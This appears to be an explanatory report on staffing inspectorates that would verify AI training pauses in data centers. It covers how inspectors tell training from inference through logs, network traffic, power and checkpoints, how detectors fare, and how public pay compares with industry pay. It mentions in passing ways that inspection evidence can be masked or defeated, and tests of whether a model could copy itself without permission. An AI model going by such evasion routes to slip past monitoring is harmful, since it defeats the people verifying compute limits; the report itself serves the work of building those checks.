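# Recruiting and keeping technically competent inspectors for AI data centers

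## What AI data center inspectors would do, and who does similar work now

An AI data center inspector would be a public official who enters the buildings where companies develop artificial intelligence and checks what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors are needed when a developer promises to stop or limit its work on more powerful systems, because someone else has to find out whether it is keeping the promise. No established inspectorate of this kind appears to exist, but there are a handful of proposals, and two government bodies, in Britain and the United States, do similar work.

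An AI model consists largely of parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A training run is the long computation that adjusts those numbers. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer questions or write software. Both run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved, and Nvidia's H100 is often the standard against which other chips are compared. An AI data center is a single building or campus where developers network thousands of these chips, because one chip would take far too long to train a leading model.

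A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop or limit training under stated conditions. Actual slowdowns can be much narrower than the word "pause" suggests. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that he still thought it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the early training will move from November to January while Anthropic sets up new computing systems to protect its models from theft.

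An outsider who wanted to confirm that delay would find the data centers still running in December, with chips busy and using electricity, because Anthropic's existing models would still be answering customers. A complete shutdown would be easy for an inspector to confirm, but developers are least likely to offer one.

Checking a pause may need people on site, mainly because the evidence that distinguishes a hall training a new model from one serving customers is mostly inside. Satellites, thermal cameras and power data can show from a distance that a building is running, but both kinds of hall draw power and give off heat. In principle, the chips could supply the evidence by sending tamper-proof reports of what they are running. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that such methods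 are still at an early stage and that owners could defeat them, for example by declining to update a chip's built-in software. They expect the need for inspections to fall as the technology matures.

Another reason is how quickly a training run can finish. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, and their paper contains a full draft treaty for doing so. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate per chip, 16,000 H100s would pass the banned amount in about seventeen hours. Large systems lose some efficiency, so the real time would be longer, but a monthly visit could still miss the whole run unless the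 site's records, which the operator keeps, showed it.

### The inspector's tasks

Inspectors would start by counting the chips in a facility and comparing them with the register its country has filed. The draft treaty requires any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Each country's register would give these chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where possible, serial numbers, and would be renewed at least every 90 days. Inspectors could also watch chips being moved between sites, which requires two weeks' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body had arranged to certify its destruction.

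A careful technician could learn much of this quickly, but the connections between chips are harder to learn. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips are networked to work together on a job. An inspector therefore has to understand the cabling to know how much computing power one training run could use.

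Inspectors need little expertise to confirm that machines are off, but a lot to confirm that running machines are doing only permitted work, because they have to tell inference from training and, where the rules allow small training runs, small runs from large ones. The draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, and reinforcement learning, in which a model produces large amounts of output while it trains and so partly resembles a model serving customers.

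An inspector's main evidence is the logs from scheduling software, power equipment and network switches, which show which job ran on which machines and for how long. The inspector compares these logs with what the operator declared. The draft treaty requires a developer to hand over all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation before starting a run above the 10^22 threshold. The technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and someone then has to detect any change outside that set.

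Inspectors would question engineers to fill gaps in the logs. They might ask why a job stopped and restarted with a different configuration, or why a block of machines is idle. The draft treaty restricts some research as well as computation, and interviewing researchers is one of the few ways to learn what they are working on.

The last task is to report discrepancies. The draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the training facility. This protects trade secrets and personal information, but it also means that an inspector who is puzzled by a log cannot take it to a better-qualified colleague at headquarters. The technical body can ask for copies of the model, so some analysis can happen elsewhere, but inspectors need enough expertise to make much of the judgment on site.

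### Two designs for an inspectorate

The draft treaty is designed for countries that do not trust each other, with the United States and China each expected to assume that the other is hiding chips. For every training run above 10^22 operations, inspectors representing both countries would therefore have to be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it begins. Either side could refuse. Inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. In the early years, before chips can report on themselves, they would have continuing physical access to the hardware.

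That calls for an unusual person or, more likely, two people, one who knows the machines and the network and one who can read training code well enough to recognize a method that is missing from the approved list. Both would have to accept long stretches away from home. The draft suggests a possible standard for accessibility, under which a team could reach any large group of chips within twelve hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, so some postings could be very remote.

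The work also requires many people. This illustration assumes that inspectors work 35 hours a week and that ten sites each have one American and one Chinese post. Keeping one post filled around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five people before allowing for holidays or training. The ten sites would therefore need about a hundred inspectors. The treaty does not require round-the-clock staffing, and a lighter schedule would reduce the number proportionally.

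Another design, called dedicated continuous supervision, is modeled on the oversight of large banks. A regulator assigns a permanent team to each leading AI company. The team has a legal right to almost any internal document, receives frequent reports and automated data feeds, meets staff from the board down, and decides what to examine more deeply. The supervision is "dedicated" because the team is attached to one company, whose habits and systems it comes to know well, and "continuous" because information flows steadily between the occasional deep examinations. The team is not necessarily based on the company's premises.

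On this view, AI inspectors mostly don't need to be permanently on site. Nuclear regulators station people at power plants because the danger lies in physical equipment, whereas bank supervisors can do nearly everything from their own offices, and AI looks closer to banking. However, close study of a model's internals should probably happen at the company to prevent leaks. The staff would therefore be more like a developer's own safety and risk managers. They would need to read an internal safety argument, find its weak step and question an executive about it, and they could do most of this from an office in a capital city.

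The two designs also differ on whether inspectors need to read training code. The treaty's inspectors review every line of it. The case for supervision holds that training algorithms are unlikely to interest a supervisor and are too commercially sensitive to share lightly. The designs differ because they have different purposes. Supervisors assess whether a company manages its risks well, which depends less on the code than on the decisions around it. Inspectors verifying a pause have to answer a more basic question about what particular machines did at particular times. For that work, the treaty's position on skills seems stronger, because somebody on the team has to know hardware and training code.

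Their argument about permanent presence is weaker. A national regulator that can compel a domestic company to produce its records, and punish it for false ones, may need only remote work and surprise visits, but rival governments have no such authority over each other. The number of resident inspectors a country needs therefore depends a good deal on whether it is checking its own companies or another country's.

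### Who does the nearest work now

Britain's AI Security Institute, the larger of the two existing bodies, is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, drawn from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its main job is testing AI models before and after release. Its researchers study, among other things, how much a model helps with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it could copy itself without permission. They can do this with access to the model and computing power, without having to count chips.

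The institute's access also does not appear to rest on a power of entry. It says its view into the companies' development work comes from close collaboration. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for stronger international guardrails at the end of November 2026, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One of his four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. He hopes the G20 countries will reach an agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It is unclear whether these checks would include data centers.

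The institute is about to grow, with an additional £120 million that the British government promised in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. Professional Security's *Budget comments* says the unit will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", in which AI systems that act on their own do things they should not. Of the new bodies in that Budget, this one comes closest to an inspectorate. Its investigators will presumably have to reconstruct from logs what a set of machines did, a skill inspectors also need. But they will start from a known incident, while an inspector checking a pause has to examine a site where nothing seems wrong. The Budget also promised a Data Centre Covenant, a set of tests for strategically important data centers. The tests described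 so far concern what a site contributes to its community and the economy.

The American body was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name probably changed because of a September 2026 executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer*, that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for American industry. According to a March presentation (NIST, 2026), CAISI measures the general abilities of American and foreign models, tests whether they could assist cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and examines how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent. Agreements with leading developers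 give it privileged access to models before and after release.

One item in the presentation does concern data centers. NIST, with CAISI and several other agencies, is to write a security standard for them, starting with an industry workshop and a study of gaps in existing standards. The standard is meant to protect data centers from attack, not to check what their owners run on them.

CAISI is also poorly placed to take on new work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). For illustration, if pay and overheads came to $250,000 a person, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Other staff have left, and the center has stopped publishing its findings.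 Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become the staff's informal line of command. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior officials would transfer there. Some observers hope the move will bring the center more money, but its current state is unlikely to attract engineers who are considering government jobs.

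The two governments that know most about advanced AI have built up staff who can test models, but an inspectorate needs people who can inspect data centers, and the skills only partly overlap. Imagine an inspector who, during a pause, finds several thousand chips running near full power at three in the morning. The engineer on duty explains that they are serving customers overseas. The log shows a job under a name that the company chose. An inspector who has run such systems would know which other records should match that account, such as the traffic between the machines, and would ask to see them. Without that experience, the inspector could only write down the explanation, and the finding that the developer is keeping its promise would rest on the developer's own word.

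## What an inspector must understand about large training runs

Training and inference leave different evidence because they use the chips together in different ways. A training run repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Software called an optimizer then adjusts the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

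In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together, and most of what an inspector needs to know follows from that.

### How engineers divide a run among chips

A leading model is too large for one chip's memory, so engineers use distributed training, in which many chips share a single run and continually exchange results. They have four common ways to divide the work, and most large runs combine several.

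Data parallelism uses several complete copies of the model. Each copy works on different examples, and at the end of every step the copies combine their gradients so that they all receive the same update. This produces a heavy burst of network traffic once per step between chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next and receives gradients back from it. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied training jobs on a large shared platform and found that these messages are small and, between any given pair of chips, all the same size. Data-parallel traffic is much heavier and comes in pieces of varying size.

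Tensor parallelism splits single calculations within a layer among several chips. It needs so much communication that engineers normally keep it inside one machine, where monitoring at the network switches cannot detect it. An inspector therefore has to know how many chips "one machine" can include. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which fast internal links join 72 chips across two racks, so traffic among them can stay off the main network.

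Expert parallelism suits models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for any given piece of text. Engineers place the experts on different chips, and every chip in the group may have to send data to every other one. The amounts depend on the text, so the traffic is less regular. This traffic occurs in both training and inference, so an inspector can't tell the two apart by its presence alone.

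Much of this exchange is collective communication, in which every chip in a group takes part and none can continue until the operation is complete. The most important collective for an inspector is the all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the copies and gives every copy the total. According to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on the company's networking equipment, healthy chips in a tightly coupled collective either send at the link's full speed or wait, and one slow chip makes all the others wait. NVIDIA's switches can record this pattern microsecond by microsecond. Standard monitoring samples too rarely to catch it, so an inspector would need to know that the finer record exists and ask for it.

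Traffic records can be informative even without the contents of the messages. Jiang and colleagues used only the time, sender, receiver, route, size and duration of each flow. Their software groups chips that exchange messages, then uses a map of the building's machines to merge groups that share machines. It uses gaps in the traffic to find the boundaries between training steps, and checks whether flow sizes are uniform to classify the type of parallelism between each pair of chips. From one minute of records covering 2,880 chips, it identified 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the people running them. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it classified 96% of the pairs correctly from a minute of records, and all of them after a correction step.

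An inspector could compare such a map with the operator's list of jobs to see if a job was missing or used more chips than declared. But the researchers used the method to separate training jobs from one another, and did not test whether it can tell a training job from a large inference job. They also did not cover expert parallelism.

### What a run leaves in power, storage and logs

*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that every chip has to finish its share of a step before any can begin the next. The chips therefore calculate and wait at the same time, so the power demand of the whole building rises and falls in a cycle. Ko and Zhu, in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), put the high-power phase at 55% to 80% of each cycle.

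Estimates of how far the power then drops vary a lot. In Ko and Zhu's model, it falls by about 30% while the chips synchronize, whereas *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on reducing these swings, gives a drop of 80% to 95% within a fraction of a second for large clusters. The difference probably depends on how much engineers overlap communication with calculation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also distinguishes three shapes of power curve: brief dips for synchronization, bursts alternating with idle intervals, and a sustained square wave. An inspector who looked for only one typical curve would therefore miss some training runs.

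Training may be running even when a data center's power draw is steady. Large swings in power can damage equipment and destabilize the electricity grid, so Meta's engineers run a program that fills the gaps between bursts of training computation with dummy calculations. Ardestani and colleagues report that the pulses from training then disappeared. A company may do this only to protect the grid, but an inspector still has to know about the practice and use other evidence.

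An inspector can look for signs of training in a data center's storage. Training runs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state that engineers can restart from after a failure. If the software saves 14 bytes per parameter, covering the parameter itself and the optimizer's working numbers, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes. Inference servers read a model's parameters when they start but don't need to write them back. Very large files that appear at regular intervals are therefore strong evidence of training, and their dates show how long it has been going on.

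The operator chooses the job names that appear in the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs. An inspector should therefore pay more attention to how many machines each job uses over time. A large training run usually holds a fixed block of machines for days or weeks, while a service for customers gains and loses machines as demand changes.

Scheduler, power, network and storage records are most useful together. When a chip fails during training, the scheduler log should show the job stopping and restarting, often with a replacement machine. Power use and network traffic should fall sharply when the job stops. The storage log should then show a large read as the chips load the last checkpoint. If the scheduler log shows a restart but the other records show no matching change, the inspector has good reason to ask the engineer on duty about it.

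### Calculating how large a run is

An operator who declares a training run will state how much computation it used, and an inspector can check the figure by multiplication. Suppose that 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, work on one run for 30 days without interruption. If their utilization is 40%, meaning that they turn 40% of their theoretical speed into useful arithmetic, the run uses about 2 × 10^25 operations.

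20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

The speed in the example is roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates a similar total for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model was much like the example. It used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which on the same assumptions comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations.

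At this rate, the run would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations after about 35 hours. The earlier figure of seventeen hours for 16,000 H100s was based on no loss of speed.

Much of the uncertainty is in the 40% utilization figure, because the number of chips and the dates come from the register and the logs. At 30% utilization the total is 1.6 × 10^25, and at 50% it is 2.6 × 10^25. The inspector also has to ask which number format the run uses, because 8-bit arithmetic can double a chip's theoretical speed. Power settings seem to matter less. When Meta raised the power limit on each chip from 960 to 1,020 watts, performance improved by only 2% to 3%.

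An engineer who has run large jobs would know roughly what utilization to expect from a given model on a given network. No established method can replace this experience. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a job's best achievable utilization and the power it should draw as an open research problem. Wasil and colleagues think that converting a building's energy use into operations may be accurate enough only to detect large violations, so electricity bills don't solve the problem.

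### Calculating how much the chips must exchange

The traffic needs a different calculation, which here assumes a trillion-parameter model with many copies, each split evenly over 64 chips. It also assumes that each gradient takes up two bytes and that the copies exchange every gradient once per ten-second step, without compression.

- Gradients on each chip: 10^12 ÷ 64 × 2 bytes ≈ 31 GB
- Exchange per chip per step: 2 × 31 GB ≈ 62 GB
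- Average rate: 62 GB × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 50 gigabits per second

The exchange is twice the size of the gradients because a standard all-reduce has two stages. Each chip sends about 31 GB while the group adds up the gradients, and about another 31 GB while the group distributes the totals. It receives the same amount over the same period.

An average of 50 gigabits per second is double the speed at which the draft treaty treats linked machines as one cluster, but it would be only about 6% of the 800 gigabits per second available to each chip in Meta's cluster. At full speed, the whole exchange would take about 0.6 seconds. An inspector who looked only at hourly averages might conclude that the network was nearly idle, whereas more frequent measurements would show a burst every ten seconds on thousands of chips at once.

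Unlike training, ordinary inference gives little reason for heavy, regular traffic between copies of a model, because copies answering different customers don't need each other's results. Traffic within a copy is much less useful as evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that both training and inference benefit from splitting work among the chips in a server. An inspector therefore has to work out which chips make up one copy before interpreting the traffic, and that requires some knowledge of how engineers divide large models among chips.

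### How well instruments recognize training

Instruments could do some of this sorting automatically. Researchers published several tests in 2026 with good results under favorable conditions, but nobody has yet tried the methods on a cluster as large as those a pause would cover.

The easiest data to collect come from counters that NVIDIA builds into its chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a large set of decision trees that vote, classified 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right 98.2% of the time, detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged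 3.1% of the other work. The paper presents the 98.2% both as a baseline for undisguised work and as a result for the whole collection, so it is unclear which runs the figure covers. The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware, scoring at least 99.4% on each model of chip when trained only on the other eight.

If the 3% false alarm rate held across 20,000 chips serving customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 600 of them in any half minute, so an inspector has to know which alarms to follow up.

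The counter readings also reach the inspector through the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead took their own measurements by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1.

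They found that the clearest sign of training was the optimizer's parameter update, when the chip is mostly moving data and its power draw drops. Every training recording in their collection contained at least one complete update. If steps take ten seconds, as in the earlier example, a five-second recording would miss the update about half the time, so whoever chooses the recording length needs to know how long steps can last.

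One power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. Their method searches the power readings for a regular cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, a technique borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It found at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a main training run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed cycle found 98% of perfectly regular runs, but only 23% when the timing of the cycle varied substantially. The timing also varies in real runs, because chips overheat and network links become congested.

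At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute sample, a building would produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days by combining evidence over time.

The results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. The power supplies in Meta's racks average over a full second, and the company logs the result every few seconds. An inspectorate probably couldn't use such records and would have to install its own meters. It would also have to set them up for the runs it expected. The search covered cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so the inspectorate would have to widen it to find a run with ten-second steps.

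Another method needs no examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of a single H200 for 23.4 hours while it ran a small, 168-million-parameter model. The detector learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, 0.6% of those in which the chip was generating text for users, and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

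This method's weakness is that someone has to record all the permitted work beforehand. Inference has two stages, reading the user's prompt and generating the answer, and they produce different probe readings. When the detector had learned only from recordings of the generating stage, it flagged every window of prompt reading and was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A different gap in the recordings made it miss training without raising any alarms. Kimpson suggests running a known training job to check that the detector reacts. An experienced engineer would probably insist on that check anyway, but a newcomer might assume from the lack of alarms that no training was taking place.

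### Cases that are hard to tell apart

Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest kind of training to distinguish from inference, because the model writes many answers to a set of problems, much as it would for customers. A program or another model then scores the answers, and the optimizer makes high-scoring ones more likely. None of the four 2026 tests above appears to have included reinforcement learning, so their error rates may not hold for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they grow more alike.

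Some signs still distinguish a reinforcement learning job from serving customers. The chips that do the training must repeatedly send updated parameters to the chips that write the answers. Each copy is two terabytes for a trillion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter. A model that serves customers needs new parameters only when the company changes the product. In reinforcement learning, the requests also come from a program inside the company, and the answers go to another program for scoring. Customer demand usually rises and falls over the day, while a reinforcement learning job can run at the same pace all night. Inspectors can check all of this in the records, but it would take someone who has run these jobs to know how often parameters normally move and how much internal traffic is ordinary.

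Fine-tuning is easier to recognize as training but harder to judge. In Ko and Zhu's model, its cycle repeats 0.3 to 0.7 times a second, which overlaps with the 0.5 to 1.5 times of a main training run. Some fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the copies have much less to exchange than in the example above. The draft treaty requires a developer to get approval when total computation reaches 10^22 operations. On the assumptions used earlier, a fine-tuning job on 64 chips would take about four and a half days to reach that total, so the inspector has to add up all the hours the job has run, including those before a restart.

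Evaluating a model on thousands of questions can also look like training, because it involves running forward passes in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their detector might confuse the two. It might also mistake other activity for training, such as machines that only read prompts, or the chips' built-in power controls, which on one model produced a cycle about every two to three seconds. To tell an evaluation from training, an inspector can check for the exchange of gradients and the saving of new parameters, neither of which occurs in an evaluation.

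Maintenance can be hard to tell from a violation because it can include real training. NVIDIA's engineers describe running training benchmarks while bringing a new network into service, and a technician might do the same after replacing a faulty machine. Such jobs should be short and follow an installation or a repair, and their checkpoints should not be kept for later use. An inspector who had never brought a cluster into service might report such a job as a violation. A few mistakes like that would make companies less willing to cooperate and governments less willing to act on the next report.

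### Which tasks need rare experience

The tasks call for two kinds of background. The first is ordinary cluster engineering, which means running any large group of networked computers, for example at a university, a cloud company or a weather service. The second is frontier-scale experience, which means having designed or run training on thousands of AI chips. Most people with frontier-scale experience work for the leading developers and their suppliers, which pay them highly to stay.

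Much of the work, such as reading chip counters, seems to fall into the first category. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) used these counters to analyze jobs at an American national supercomputing center, which is a public employer. Frontier-scale experience matters most when the records are complete but their meaning is unclear. It also matters in what Wasil and colleagues call developer inspections, which include interviews, audits of training records and possibly code reviews.

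An inspectorate could therefore probably fill most of its posts with cluster engineers and employ a few frontier-scale specialists. The specialists would have to travel to the facility, because the draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data out of it. The division below is a judgment based on the evidence above, because no inspectorate exists that could have tested it.

| Task | Evidence | Skill | Experience needed |
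|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips and check the register | Racks, serial numbers, delivery and repair records | Identifying hardware | Ordinary cluster engineering |
| Work out which chips can train together | Cabling, switch settings, internal links | High-speed networking | Ordinary cluster engineering, with training on AI hardware |
| Check that the records agree | Scheduler logs, power, traffic, storage | System administration | Ordinary cluster engineering |
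| Install and calibrate meters | Power readings, recordings of permitted work | Electrical measurement and statistics | Ordinary engineering, with frontier-scale advice on step times |
| Identify data-parallel training | Regular bursts between copies, checkpoints | Knowledge of distributed training | Ordinary cluster engineering, with training |
| Estimate total computation | Chip count, hours, number format, utilization | Judging what utilization is plausible | Frontier-scale |
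| Recognize reinforcement learning | Movement of parameters, origin of requests, scoring programs | Knowledge of how developers run it | Frontier-scale |
| Judge fine-tuning, tests and maintenance | Job length, repair records, saved files | Commissioning and operating clusters | Ordinary cluster engineering, with frontier-scale advice in disputed cases |
| Review training code and question researchers | Code, training records, interviews | Designing training methods | Frontier-scale |

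## How far government pay falls short of industry pay

Governments can normally pay an inspector at most about $200,000 a year. A leading AI developer pays the engineers who keep its training runs working 1.5 to just over 2 times that in salary, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary. But most inspectors could come from jobs that pay much less, so the gap for them would be small.

News about AI pay gives a different impression because it tends to focus on a few celebrity researchers. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions one who reportedly joined Meta for more than $1 billion and left after a year. An inspectorate needs a few people with frontier-scale experience, but not celebrity researchers. Their pay should be compared with that of training-infrastructure engineers, who find out why a run on thousands of chips has slowed down or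 crashed.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as pay. Base pay is salary alone, while total compensation also includes bonuses and the yearly value of equity (shares or rights to shares). Developers advertise base pay but rarely say how much equity comes with it. Their accounts report equity only as a total for the whole staff, so an estimate for one kind of engineer has to combine advertised salaries with that total.

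### What developers advertise

The industry job closest to a specialist inspector's is probably the one described in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* (2026), which has a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The engineer keeps large reinforcement learning runs going and fixes whatever stops them, including hardware failures, numerical errors and inference bottlenecks. Someone with a few years of this work would know how often parameters normally move between chips and what utilization to expect, which are two of the hardest things for an inspector to judge. OpenAI also offers equity, and a bonus for eligible employees, but doesn't state the amounts.

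OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Core Network Engineering* lists pay of $230,000 to $342,000, also before equity. This engineer builds and runs the networks that connect the chips, and would be well qualified to determine which chips could train a model together by examining cables and switch settings.

Pay is much lower for the ordinary cluster engineering that most inspection tasks require. The median American network and systems administrator earned a little under $100,000 in 2024. People who run large clusters earn more, but many of them work for universities, national laboratories and hosting companies, which don't give staff nearly as much equity as OpenAI does.

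### What governments offer

Britain's AI Security Institute pays technical staff on five levels, which it lists in its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. Each salary consists of a civil service base and a technical allowance. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base to the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance, according to a second notice, its *Expression of Interest*. The last column below applies that rate to the current base.

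| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–34,150 | £11,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–46,460 | £14,100 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–51,835 | £18,300 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–58,525 | £22,200 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £22,200 |

The generous British public pension therefore offsets less of the pay gap than it could. The institute contributes about £22,200 a year at the top level, whereas the same rate on the whole salary would be £42,000. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 adds nothing to the pension. A rise in base pay does not necessarily increase take-home pay, either. The institute has raised the top-level base by £1,870 from the £74,605 in the older notice, but it cut the allowance by the same amount, so the salary is still £145,000.

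In the United States, CAISI has advertised for technical staff in two of NIST's own pay bands. They correspond roughly to grades 13 to 15 of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees. In the Washington area, those grades pay from about $120,000 to about $197,000, the legal cap for most federal staff in 2026. The law allows some agencies to pay more.

Lower government pay has traditionally come with job security, but CAISI's offer is less secure. The appointment may be extended for up to four years without a new competition. The first year may be a trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. CAISI is hiring under a special procedure for occupations where NIST has a severe shortage of candidates, so the current terms probably don't attract enough people even for testing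 models.

The European Union's AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, on the EU institutions' shared pay scale. Their basic salaries run from roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year. The jobs are worth more than that, because allowances can add to the salary and staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. Even so, these salaries are well below those OpenAI advertises.

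### What company averages include

Company accounts suggest a far larger gap. Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Kabir puts the average at $106,920 per employee a month, or about $1.28 million a year.

OpenAI's British subsidiary, which had an average of 110 employees in 2025, spent about £87.3 million on wages and about £168 million on equity awards that year, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney that summarizes press reports on the company's accounts. That is about £2.32 million per employee, more than double the 2024 figure. Without equity, the average was £794,000.

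Neither average is what a training-infrastructure engineer earns, partly because Anthropic's bill includes benefits and payroll taxes, some of which employees never see as pay. About $1.1 billion of the bill was stock, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). The remaining $600 million or so, which covers salary, benefits and taxes, is about $460,000 per employee a year. This is only slightly above the top of OpenAI's range for the training engineer, so most of the difference between advertised pay and Anthropic's average is stock.

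Equity is also the hardest part to value. Anthropic grants many of its employees restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that they receive once they meet certain conditions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that the company would start recording the cost of these units only in the quarter when it went public. It went public in November, so the third-quarter bill leaves out that cost, and the reported average is too low in this respect. At the end of June, Anthropic expected to spread $23.7 billion of the cost over an average of about 2.1 years. Divided evenly among 5,300 employees, that would add very roughly $2 million a year per employee.

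Kabir's average is also too low because Anthropic has been hiring quickly. Its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Dividing by the September headcount gives Kabir's average, but the company presumably had fewer people for much of the quarter.

Averages mislead mainly because a few very large holdings raise them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that, at Anthropic's initial public offering price of $83 a share, its outstanding employee options and stock units cover shares worth about $44 million per employee. Subtracting the fixed price employees must pay to buy shares with their options would lower that average by only about $1 million. Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán, hàng nghìn nhân viên*, a Vietnamese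 newspaper report, cites estimates by Hill.com, which tracks stakes in private companies, that about 2,800 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. By those estimates, the median employee has a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

Hill.com's chief executive says that joining early mattered much more than seniority. A junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 has probably done considerably better than a senior one who joined in early 2026. An inspectorate could therefore need to make very different offers to two engineers with the same skills and the same job.

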